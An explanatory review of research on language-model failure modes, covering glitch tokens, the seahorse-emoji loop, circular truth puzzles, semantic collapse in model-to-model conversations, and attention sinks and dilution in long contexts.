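The same problem affects the total counts. Li and colleagues catalogued 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models, about 4% of the three vocabularies they tested. Zhang and colleagues used a single request to repeat the token and required an exact match, and 6,425 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens failed. It is unlikely that a fifth of such a small vocabulary was barely trained. Many of the failures are probably fragments like "ysics", which the model has seen often but never had to write alone.

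Wu and colleagues found higher average entropy for glitch tokens than for normal ones in all ten models, although a search that looks for high entropy may exaggerate the difference. In repetition loops, by contrast, entropy is close to zero. A monitor that checks only for falling entropy would therefore miss glitch tokens, but developers can screen the vocabulary for them once, before anyone uses the model.

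### From a bad embedding to a strange answer

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where the problem appears inside Llama 2. They ran the model on 6,425 prompts with glitch tokens and an equal number with normal tokens, and recorded its activity before it produced any output. The MLP activations formed a dense cluster for normal tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens, and the attention weights were also distributed differently. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the attention weights lay mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

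The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, towards the end of the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance at the start grows as it passes through the layers. That may be right, but the late layers also prepare the next token, so they should differ whenever a model is about to repeat one string correctly and get another wrong, whatever caused the mistake. The layer measurements therefore give little evidence of where the failure starts.

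To repair glitch tokens, they recorded the range of MLP activations that normal tokens produce and moved the glitch tokens' activations towards it. This restored correct repetition for an average of 50% of the glitch tokens in five models, so abnormal MLP activity must contribute to many of the failures. Moving activations into a normal range adds no information about which string the user typed. For the tokens that recovered, that information must already have been in the network, and the abnormal activity was preventing the model from using it.

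This may not apply to the worst cases. The definition counts a fifth of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, so the repaired half could consist largely of ordinary fragments, which have well-trained embeddings. A separate repair rate for tokens that hardly occurred in training would be useful. Repeating a string is also easier than understanding it, so a model that can copy "TheNitrome" may still interpret it as a curry.

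Researchers have thus established that the cause at the input is an embedding that training hardly changed. They understand only roughly how it affects the rest of the model, through abnormal attention and MLP activity that grows in the later layers. They have not identified specific heads or neurons that explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute" rather than another word. There may be no simple explanation, since an untrained embedding is an arbitrary input that the model never learned to handle.

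### Preventing glitch tokens

OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, according to an update Rumbelow and Watkins added to their post. A general fix has to start earlier. Land and Bartolo advise developers to prepare text in the same way for the tokenizer and the model. They also recommend converting every token to text and back, which exposes tokens that no input can produce, and looking for undertrained tokens after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. For a finished model, stopping the tokenizer from using the bad token would often be enough. The string would then reach the model in smaller pieces, as "Nit" and "rome" did.

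The four searches date from 2024, and even the newest models in Wu and colleagues' comparison are now more than two years old, so their counts don't describe current systems. Odd tokens in model vocabularies are still a concern. Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, reports that Chinese gambling phrases have appeared unprompted in ChatGPT conversations and programming tools, and that researchers have found concentrations of spam expressions in model vocabularies. He notes that this doesn't establish a common cause. Undertrained tokens would be a surprising explanation, because they cause trouble when a user types them, and training pushes their output probability towards zero.

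### The seahorse emoji

The opposite problem is a request for a symbol that no token can express, such as a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. On 6 September 2025, an X user posted an example of ChatGPT failing to acknowledge this, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, and people began trying the question on other models. A typical reply contains a claim that the emoji exists, a fish or horse emoji, an acknowledgment of the mistake, and another attempt. Some replies contain a long series of animals.

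The best-known explanation comes from the programmer Theia Vogel, whose analysis Spicker (2026) describes in *The Model Has No Seahorse*. Vogel used the logit lens, a method introduced in *interpreting GPT*, which applies the output matrix to the hidden state after an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to see which tokens score highest. In the late layers, the top tokens suggested a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". A model normally prepares an emoji this way, because its last hidden state has to resemble the row of the output matrix for the token it is about to write. There is no row for a seahorse emoji, so the model writes a different emoji, the one whose row is closest.

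Models can write many emoji that have no single token of their own by using a sequence of several tokens, each standing for part of the character's code. The seahorse emoji has no such sequence because it has no code.

The wrong emoji is then part of the text, where the model can identify it as a fish, but its next attempt starts from the same combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" and fails in the same way. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports another account, which gives more weight to the wording. On this account, statements followed by corrections are common in training text, so once the model has written a wrong emoji, a correction becomes the most probable continuation. This may help to explain why the model keeps going, and it is compatible with the first account, which explains why the emoji is wrong.

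Neither is well tested. The logit lens shows what a hidden state resembles, which counts as co-occurrence on the scale used here. It also requires access to a model's internals, so the evidence for closed models can only be their replies. Spicker lists two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, among those Vogel examined. Researchers could test the account in an open model by removing the "seahorse" part of the late hidden state. If the account is right, the model should then choose its emoji without favouring sea animals or horses.

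| | Glitch token | Seahorse emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string or symbol exist? | Yes, as a token in the vocabulary | No |
| What the model has to work with | An embedding that carries little or no meaning | A clear combination of two familiar ideas |
| Where the failure starts | At the input | At the output, after a false belief |
| Typical reply | An unrelated word, an evasion or an insult | A related emoji, then corrections |
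| Evidence for the cause | Correct predictions of new cases in many models | Readings of hidden states, and replies |

More factual training might help the model, because it has learned the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. Spicker disagrees, arguing that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its means of expression falls short. Vogel, as quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked up the false claim from the many people who believe it, or inferred it from all the other sea animals that have emoji. A proposed seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018. A model that had learned this could state in its first sentence that the emoji doesn't exist, and would never need to produce it.

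The seahorse failure resembles the one in which missing episode titles sent the largest Gemma 4 model into endless self-correction. In both cases, the model commits to an answer it can't supply, and it keeps going because it can recognise that its answers are wrong.

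## Self-referential prompts and models that read their own output

A model that corrects its wrong seahorse emoji is responding to text it has just written. People call this self-reference, but they also use the word for a prompt about itself, such as "This sentence is false", which a model reads once like any other prompt. Neither kind changes the model's weights, unlike retraining on generated data, where developers train a new model on text that earlier models wrote. Misjudging a paradox and looping can each happen without the other, so the two kinds need separate evidence.

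### Statements whose truth never settles

The self-referential sentence "This sentence has five words" is true, but "This sentence is false" has no consistent truth value, because assuming either value implies the other. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tests whether self-reference itself causes errors in language models, or whether errors arise only when a statement has no consistent truth value.

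Bae posted the first version of this paper in April 2026 as *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*. It compared models' internal activity on 14 groups of prompts. Activity was stable on plain self-reference and was disturbed mainly on paradoxes whose truth value never settles. These paradoxes differed from plain self-reference in 281 of 397 comparisons, but from hard reasoning problems in only 56 of 397. Much of the disturbance may therefore have come from the paradoxes' difficulty.

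One of the measures was the effective rank of attention, which estimates how many distinct attention patterns a group of tokens uses. Put each token's attention weights in one row of a matrix, and let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of that matrix, which give the strength of its independent patterns. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

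The table shows two tokens that can each attend to two earlier positions.

| First token's weights | Second token's weights | Singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1, 0.2 | 1.57 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 |

In the last row, each token spreads its attention as widely as possible, but the effective rank is at its lowest because both tokens attend in the same way. A high effective rank therefore means that tokens attend differently from one another, not that each token attends to many positions.

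### Circular problems that have a solution

The current version of the study uses much closer comparisons. Suppose statement A is "B is true," B is "C is false," and C is "A is false and B is true." Following the references doesn't settle any of the values, because each depends on another that is still unknown. But checking all eight combinations shows that exactly one is consistent, with A and B true and C false, so the problem isn't a paradox even though it looks like one.

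Bae wrote 56 problems of this kind, with four to six statements each, and asked four open models whether a given statement was true, false, undetermined or part of an inconsistent set. "Inconsistent" was never the correct answer. Each problem had two twins with the same solution. In the grounded twin, Bae replaced enough references with the constants TRUE and FALSE to break every cycle, so a reader can work out each value in turn. The constraint twin has the same logic, written as a list of conditions on bits, with no statements about truth.

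| Answers of "inconsistent" | Circular problem | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% |
| Correct answers, average | 32% | 72% | 18% |

On average, the models gave this wrong answer 31 percentage points more often on circular problems than on their grounded twins. Every model gave it more often on the circular problems, though the difference in Llama-3.2-11B could be due to chance.

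Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. The models rarely called the constraint twins inconsistent, even though these were harder than the circular problems. Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain it either, since every model assigned the circular problems a higher probability per token than their grounded twins. The gap was about the same when Bae replaced true and false statements with registers that are on or off.

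Each twin still differs from the circular problem in more than one way. In 21 of the 56 grounded twins, the statement in question refers only to constants, so the answer is almost explicit in the prompt. The constraint twins are longer and have a different format. But together, the two comparisons are good evidence that circular statements about truth lead models to report a contradiction.

The models seem to respond to how a problem looks. Bae also included 36 circular problems that have no solution. The models correctly called these inconsistent 64% of the time, but only 16% of the time when the same logic was written as constraints. A model that reports a contradiction whenever truth statements refer to each other in a circle would be right about "This sentence is false" but wrong about every circular problem that has a solution.

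There is weaker evidence that self-reference is harmless when its truth value settles. In a small set of ordinary sentences, models answered "inconsistent" 23 points less often when the self-reference settled than when it didn't. Most of this difference came from false sentences, where the unsettled version claimed to be both true and false. That version has one consistent truth value, false, but a model could easily mistake a contradictory claim for an inconsistent problem. For true sentences, the difference was 9 points and came entirely from Llama-3.2-11B.

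### Whether paradoxes break the output

A well-written answer with the wrong verdict is a fluent error rather than a degenerate output. The closest measure of breakdown in Bae's results is the share of responses that didn't end with the single, clearly marked verdict the prompt required. This was 6% for circular problems, 0.2% for grounded twins and 10% for constraint twins, so it rose with difficulty rather than with circularity. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which reasons at length and sometimes reached the 4,096-token limit.

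Models can get stuck in loops on paradox-like puzzles, such as the LoopBench task about people who accuse one another of lying. But puzzles of that type always contain a cycle, so we can't use a high loop rate on them to separate the effect of the cycle from that of difficulty.

Bae also looked for the correct answer in the models' hidden states, using a probe trained on 128 true and false arithmetic statements. The probe, applied at the end of the question, separated true from false answers in the grounded twins with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85 across models. On circular problems it was no better than chance, at 0.44 to 0.51. It did little better on the constraint twins, but the models rarely called those inconsistent, so the error doesn't occur every time the probe can't read the answer.

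A later split of the data further weakens the probe result. In 27 of the grounded twins, the value in question settles in the first step, and the probe could read the correct answer much more easily than in the matching circular problems. In the other 29, where the value takes two to four steps to settle, the difference almost vanished. The probe may have detected answers that were nearly explicit in the prompt, rather than a chain of truth values that the network had worked out.

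Bae predicted that circular problems would raise the effective rank of attention. When the wording was closely matched, the rank instead fell by 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the direction of the change varied between models and layers. This casts doubt on how much of the disturbance in the first version came from paradox itself. The changes to the prompts are good causal evidence about what leads to the wrong verdict, but because Bae's current analysis doesn't alter any hidden states or switch off any components, its evidence about what happens inside the network is only correlational.

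### Three models talking with no outside input

In the second kind of self-reference, each output becomes part of the next input. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model exchange messages with no topic, task or outside information. In every round, each copy received recent messages and older ones retrieved from a memory, then wrote a new message. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each, with 1,000 rounds per run.

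They used a separate model to convert the text of each ten-round block into a vector $e_t$ that represents its meaning. The distance of block $t$ from the start of the conversation is

$$D_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1)$$

A value of zero means the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers also measured how far apart separate runs were, counted the different words used so far, and calculated the Vendi score. This score works much like effective rank but applies to similarities between messages. It falls when the messages in a block mean nearly the same thing.

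The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning changed little. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.192. Kong and colleagues call this pattern semantic collapse. The distance rose early and then leveled off, which shows that the conversations stayed near their starting point, not that their range shrank. The direct evidence for shrinking is a drop of just 0.020 in the Vendi score, also scaled from 0 to 1, between the early and late rounds.

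The difference from human conversation was much larger. Kong and colleagues took six open-ended Reddit discussions and had four models write about the same topics at the same length. The human discussions moved 0.140 further from their starting points and had Vendi scores 0.313 higher. The two Vendi comparisons divided the text differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they suggest that the models' writing was less varied than people's from the start, and that this matters more than any narrowing over time.

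When a single model read only its own output, its distance from the start also rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the pattern doesn't require conversation.

### Attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, usually with three runs of 200 rounds per model. The table shows some of the most informative interventions.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
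| Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 (Phi-4) | Vocabulary grew 36-fold, but average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 |
| Removing the memory | More varied words, but less varied meaning |
| Reducing the model's tendency to agree | Agreement bias fell by 58%, but the conversation was no more varied |
| Mixing models from different developers | No reliable gain |
| Inserting random disturbances every 30 rounds | Diversity fluctuated, with no reliable gain |
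| Training the model to produce diverse output | Separate runs differed more, because each repeated different nonsense |

The first and last rows show a weakness in the measures. At a temperature of 2, text is often close to a random jumble of words, and a model that summarises meaning can represent different jumbles in similar ways. The distance between them is then small even though the words vary enormously. After the diversity training, the distance between runs was large because the runs had broken down in different ways. A reader has to check the text to interpret a rise or fall in distance.

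The results also don't show that the interventions are useless. With three runs per condition and a strict correction for the number of tests, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

### Induction heads in the loop

Kong and colleagues looked for a mechanism by replaying conversation transcripts through Llama 3 8B and tracking its attention heads. Heads that became more active during the conversation were disproportionately likely to behave like induction heads, and retrieval of earlier sequences strengthened slightly over time.

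The researchers examined 759 points at which an induction head could continue a sequence from earlier in the conversation. The token that would continue the sequence had a logit 3.92 higher on average than matched alternatives. A gap of that size between two tokens makes one about 50 times as probable as the other. The continuing token was the model's top choice in 61% of cases.

This makes copying a plausible contributor. However, a longer conversation contains more phrases for induction heads to match, so the heads would probably become more active even if they had no effect on the range of topics. Kong and colleagues didn't ablate the heads, and they describe the feedback only as a candidate mechanism. The case for copying would be much stronger if ablating the heads during a live conversation let the conversation move further from its starting point while the text stayed coherent.

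The models also didn't converge on the same kind of text. A classifier trained on shorter conversations could still identify which model had written the late rounds. On average, it assigned the correct model a probability of 0.97 for text by GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.99 for text by Claude Sonnet 5. If these conversations do settle into particular states, those states seem to differ between models.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern and other endpoints

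The best-known example of such a state comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual thanks and then to little more than symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, an attractor being a state that a changing system tends to settle into. Kong and colleagues' conversations used a growing variety of words, so the two patterns are quite different on the surface. Only the last phase of the Claude conversations comes close to degenerate output.

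One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every reply were 5% warmer than the last, the fortieth would be about seven times as warm as the starting point. This would explain how a weak tendency in one answer could dominate a long conversation, but Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as poorly understood.

The researchers looked for endpoints in other models by staging 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one copy of a model supporting a position and another opposing it. They represented each message as a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach. Conversations from different models started in a shared region and then moved apart, even when both copies were neutral discussants. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

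One of their statistics is less informative than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two sets of endpoints, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are their spreads, the score works out as

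$$S_A = \frac{\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B \rVert^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A}$$

This is above 1 whenever the neighbour's endpoints vary. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The eight scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and four were below 2. A low score doesn't rule out separation, because a neighbour with tightly grouped endpoints also lowers it. The plots and repeated runs are therefore better evidence than the scores.

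When different models debated each other, they moved towards their partner's usual style to different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled other models strongly towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A model's endpoint therefore depends on which other model is writing. Twenty turns are also too few to tell whether a conversation would return to the same state after a disturbance, which is what the word "attractor" normally implies.

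### What happens after the conversation

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) reports on 60-message conversations between copies of the same model, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Several models reached the spiritual bliss state, so it isn't unique to Claude Opus 4.

The researchers then used each finished conversation as the context for new questions, including surveys about the nature of the world and requests for dangerous scientific information. The conversations shifted the models' survey answers and made their responses to the dangerous requests safer. Responses were safest after conversations that had reached spiritual bliss. A model that ignored a request and continued meditating would presumably count as safe too, so the improvement doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement.

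The models may have changed because of the contemplative language they read, rather than because it was their own output. In the same study, a 171-word contemplative prompt with no conversation also increased safety and moved survey answers towards a view of the world as safer and more alive. A long exchange about unity and gratitude puts similar language into the context. Lopez-Sola and colleagues could test this by giving a model a transcript written by another model or a person, and comparing the effect with that of its own conversation.

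The survey results also suggest that these models could still respond to something new. A conversation may end in near-empty messages because neither copy asks a question, and a question from outside may be enough to restart it.

### Rewriting the same text fifty times

A simpler loop has no conversation history. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence, then gave them only the new version to rephrase, and continued for 50 rounds. They used 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news.

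Under greedy decoding, the text soon fell into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between beginning and starting "with a prologue" until the run ended. As in Vera Zúñiga's two-token test, some cycle is inevitable when the same input always produces the same output.

At temperature 0.7, the models usually went much longer before repeating a sentence and produced far more distinct versions. Longer starting sentences generally allowed more variation, though how strongly length mattered depended on the model and the type of text. Changing the instruction between rounds also produced more versions. Some sentences still recurred when the researchers alternated between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

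Whether diversity rises or falls depends partly on which runs one compares. If the starting text is equally likely to be any of four sentences, the entropy over whole sentences is 2 bits. It falls to zero if greedy rewriting turns all four into the same sentence. But if every run starts from the same sentence, the entropy starts at zero, and any randomness in the rewriting can only increase it.

Geng and colleagues also prove a result about different starting points. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two probability distributions over starting sentences, and let $P$ stand for one round of rewriting. Then

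$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(XP \parallel YP) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X \parallel Y)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Repeated rewriting can therefore make it harder to tell where a text came from, and can never make it easier. It doesn't follow that all texts become alike. If each round chose at random from the same thousand sentences, the starting point would be lost after one step, but the output would remain diverse. Kong and colleagues cite a closely related principle as an analogy for collapse, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove collapse is unavoidable.

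A count of distinct sentences doesn't measure whether their meaning varies. "The story commences" and "the narrative begins" count as different, although they mean nearly the same thing. A model told to preserve meaning should stay close to the original anyway. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep producing new wording while repeatedly reading its own output, which is consistent with the growing vocabulary in Kong and colleagues' conversations. It doesn't show that models in a free conversation would keep raising new subjects.

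Paragraphs also behave differently from shorter text. When the researchers rewrote whole paragraphs with sampling, exact copies of earlier paragraphs seldom appeared within 50 rounds, but individual sentences often returned. A test that checks only for repeated messages could miss these sentences.

### Depth, paradox and outside input

None of these studies shows that deeper self-reference causes collapse. Bae mainly compares truth values that settle with ones that don't, rather than shallow self-reference with deep. That difference explains a tendency to report contradictions, but paradox itself isn't the trigger, because the circular problems have solutions.

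In closed loops, greater depth also means a longer context, more of the model's own phrases and more distance from the last outside input. In Kong and colleagues' conversations, most of the change happened early, and the measures then generally levelled off. If each pass through the model did further damage, the narrowing should have continued.

A lack of outside input is a more plausible explanation for the limited range of these conversations, but researchers haven't isolated its effect either. The people on Reddit brought different experiences and news from elsewhere, but they also wrote in different styles. The random disturbances came closest to a direct test and didn't reliably help, though noise may be a poor substitute for a relevant new fact.

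A better test would keep the number and length of messages fixed and replace every tenth message with one written by a person. In a control group, the replacements would come from an unrelated conversation by the same model. If only the human messages widened the range of meaning, widening it would require outside information. If both kinds widened it equally, interrupting the model's own history would be enough.

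## Breakdown in long contexts

When a long conversation or document outgrows the memory that a program sets aside for it, the output can suddenly turn to gibberish. If it fits in memory but is more than the model can use well, the output stays fluent while the answers gradually get worse. Attention sinks explain the sudden collapse well. The gradual decline has several possible causes, and extra length alone sometimes has no effect.

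### Sudden collapse when the first tokens leave memory

A program that runs a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and one way to limit it is window attention, which keeps only the most recent entries. Xiao and colleagues found that the model's predictions collapsed as soon as the program deleted the entries for the first tokens, although we might expect the model to lose only information about distant events.

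In one test, Llama-2-13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache that held 1,024. When the cache kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158, about as bad as guessing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60. The cache was the same size each time, and the line breaks carried none of the book's content, so neither a lack of memory nor the loss of the opening's meaning can explain the high perplexity.

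The softmax function can explain why a model's output breaks down when the program deletes the first token from a long context. Suppose an attention head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 20% to everything else. After the deletion, the remaining weights must still sum to one, so each becomes five times as large. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds five times as much irrelevant content, and the same happens in many other heads at once.

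The damage varied widely between models. The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, with the total cache size fixed for each model.

| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

Pythia and Falcon got worse but didn't collapse. If attention sinks cause the collapse, these two models should rely less on the first token than Llama does.

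Xiao and colleagues also gave chat models a continuous stream of multiple-choice questions. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.3% of the easier set correctly when given the questions one at a time. In the stream, it scored 0.1% with window attention and 91.4% when the program also kept the first four tokens. Guessing would score far above 0.1%, so the model was no longer giving usable answers with window attention.

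Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a special token at the start of every training text. Keeping that one token was enough for a perplexity of 18.0, and deleting it raised perplexity to 1,235. An ordinary model of the same size reached only 27.9 without its first tokens, so training had made the first model depend on the special token. Another small model had a perplexity of 29,214 without its first tokens, even though it used a version of softmax whose weights can sum to less than one, which should have made a sink unnecessary. That version works like an extra token whose score is always zero, and such a token may not attract enough attention to replace a sink. Gu and colleagues later removed the first-token sink by adding an extra key that the model could learn.

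Deleting the sink causes the failure and keeping it prevents it, on new text and in several models, so this evidence gets the top grade on the scale from the first section. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* lists Hugging Face's software, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and OpenAI's models among the systems that use this fix, keeping the sink.

The fix keeps the output fluent but doesn't restore deleted text. Llama-2 and other models stayed stable over 4 million tokens, but they could use only the first four tokens and the recent ones. In a question-answering test that ran to nearly 120,000 tokens, each answer appeared only 20 lines before its question.

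### How attention thins out

Accuracy can also fall when the needed fact is still in memory. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models used information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information at either end. In 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber, of the company Chroma, tested 18 leading models and called the general decline in accuracy on longer inputs "context rot". Both studies changed the length and the content of the input together, so they couldn't separate the effects of each.

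The softmax formula suggests how each might matter. If the needed token scores $\Delta$ above each of $N$ filler tokens, its share of a head's attention is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of 10, the needed token's weight before rescaling is about 22,000 times that of a filler token.

| Other tokens in the text | Share of attention on the needed token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 96% |
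| 32,000 filler tokens | 41% |
| 1,000,000 filler tokens | 2% |
| 1,000 filler tokens and one equal rival | 49% |

The first three rows show dilution, in which many weak scores add up. A model can offset this by giving the needed token a larger lead over the filler. To hold 96% of the attention among a million filler tokens, the needed token would have to score about 17 above them instead of 10. The last row shows competition, where a larger lead over the filler doesn't help because two tokens with the same score can never get more than half the attention each. Adding one such competitor reduces the needed token's share nearly as much as adding 31,000 filler tokens.

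### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of length from the effect of competing statements in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the river's code. The rest was either neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or more statements of the same form about randomly chosen nouns. The length of the text and the position of the original statement were the same in both cases.

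Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy in four of the five models. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an accuracy of at least 0.96 up to 32,000 tokens, and three others showed the same pattern up to 4,000. The accuracy of the fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens. When the filler consisted of statements in the same format as the evidence, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

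Statements that gave the river a different code caused nearly all the harm. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without any such statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements about other nouns had little effect. But a text with two codes for the river has no clear answer, since both statements have the same form and nothing marks one as correct. If a text gave $k$ other codes for the river, a perfect reader who divided the probability equally would give the original code a probability of $1/(k+1)$. The table compares the resulting loss, $\ln(k+1)$, with the loss Liu measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens. A loss of 1 means that the probability of the original code fell to about 37% of its value in a short text.

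| Rival codes in the text | Measured loss | Loss from dividing probability equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

Even a perfect reader would therefore have about half of this loss. The rest may come from overconfidence. For example, a model that always favours the latest statement would be right as often as one that chooses at random, but its average loss would be higher. The very low accuracy at longer lengths should be interpreted with the same caution, because the average text of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rival codes. Liu's advice to remove contradictions from a model's input is sensible, but the experiment is weaker evidence that models fail to retrieve facts they could have found.

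Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received. For each model and setting, Liu picked the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text and tracked their attention to it in longer ones. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero while the evidence received at least about 35% of these heads' attention, and rose steeply below that.

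These figures mostly reflect the difference between texts with and without rivals. Among texts without rivals, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answer changed, so this is only a correlation. A model that prefers a rival code will presumably attend to it more, whatever made it prefer that code.

### Tasks where length still hurts

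Other experiments suggest that length alone can lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when that information came right before the question. As a remedy, they propose having the model recite the relevant passages and then solve the problem from this shorter text.

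Their most direct test hid the filler from attention but left the position numbers unchanged, so a relevant passage could be 30,000 positions from the question with nothing visible in between. When Liu repeated this on exam questions, two models' accuracy fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. But masking also lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the secret-code task by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, where visible filler didn't lower it at all. Training doesn't prepare a model for a huge gap in positions, so the masked test probably overstates how much ordinary length reduces accuracy.

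Results for visible filler are mixed. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. Blank space contains no rival facts, so competition between statements can't explain that drop. Liu didn't test longer visible filler on these questions. Retrieving a code also requires only copying, whereas answering an exam question requires working out an answer, which may be easier to disrupt.

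### Rotation and the limits of position encoding

The cost of masking shows that distance itself can matter. The rotation of queries and keys that LLaMA-2 and most other recent models use to encode distance is called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. At a distance of $m$ tokens, the score is

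$$S(m) = \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} r_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n), \qquad \omega_n = B^{-n/h}$$

Here $h$ is the number of pairs, $r_n$ and $\varphi_n$ depend on the content of the two tokens, and $B$ is a constant called the base. With 64 pairs and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3, the fastest pair turns by about 57 degrees per token. Over 32,768 tokens, it makes 5,215 full turns, while the slowest pair makes about a hundredth of a turn.

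In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) derive two ways this can fail. In semantic reversal, distance changes which token a head prefers. A query for "country" might match "France" better than "chair" when both are nearby, but match "chair" better at some greater distance. In positional insensitivity, moving a token by one place hardly changes its score, so the head can't tell neighbouring positions apart. That matters if the model has to find the item just after a given one.

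The fast pairs protect against insensitivity but cause reversal. Over a long text, their contributions add up to something like random noise. If "France" leads "chair" by twice the standard deviation of this noise, "chair" still scores higher at about 2% of distances. If the lead is one standard deviation, "chair" scores higher at 16%. Weakening the fast pairs reduces the noise but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

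Longer texts make this trade-off harder because slow pairs begin to behave like fast ones. A pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token turns by only about 6 degrees over 1,000 tokens, but makes about 16 turns over a million. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a comparison between two tokens must fail in one of these two ways beyond some length. The theorem covers a single comparison in a single head, and a model can use different heads for content and position, so the theorem doesn't set a maximum length for whole models.

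An earlier analysis, *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), derives a minimum RoPE base for each context length. With an unsuitable base, a model can maintain low perplexity on long text but lose the ability to retrieve information from it. Perplexity can therefore fail to reveal gradual breakdown, although it shows sudden collapse clearly.

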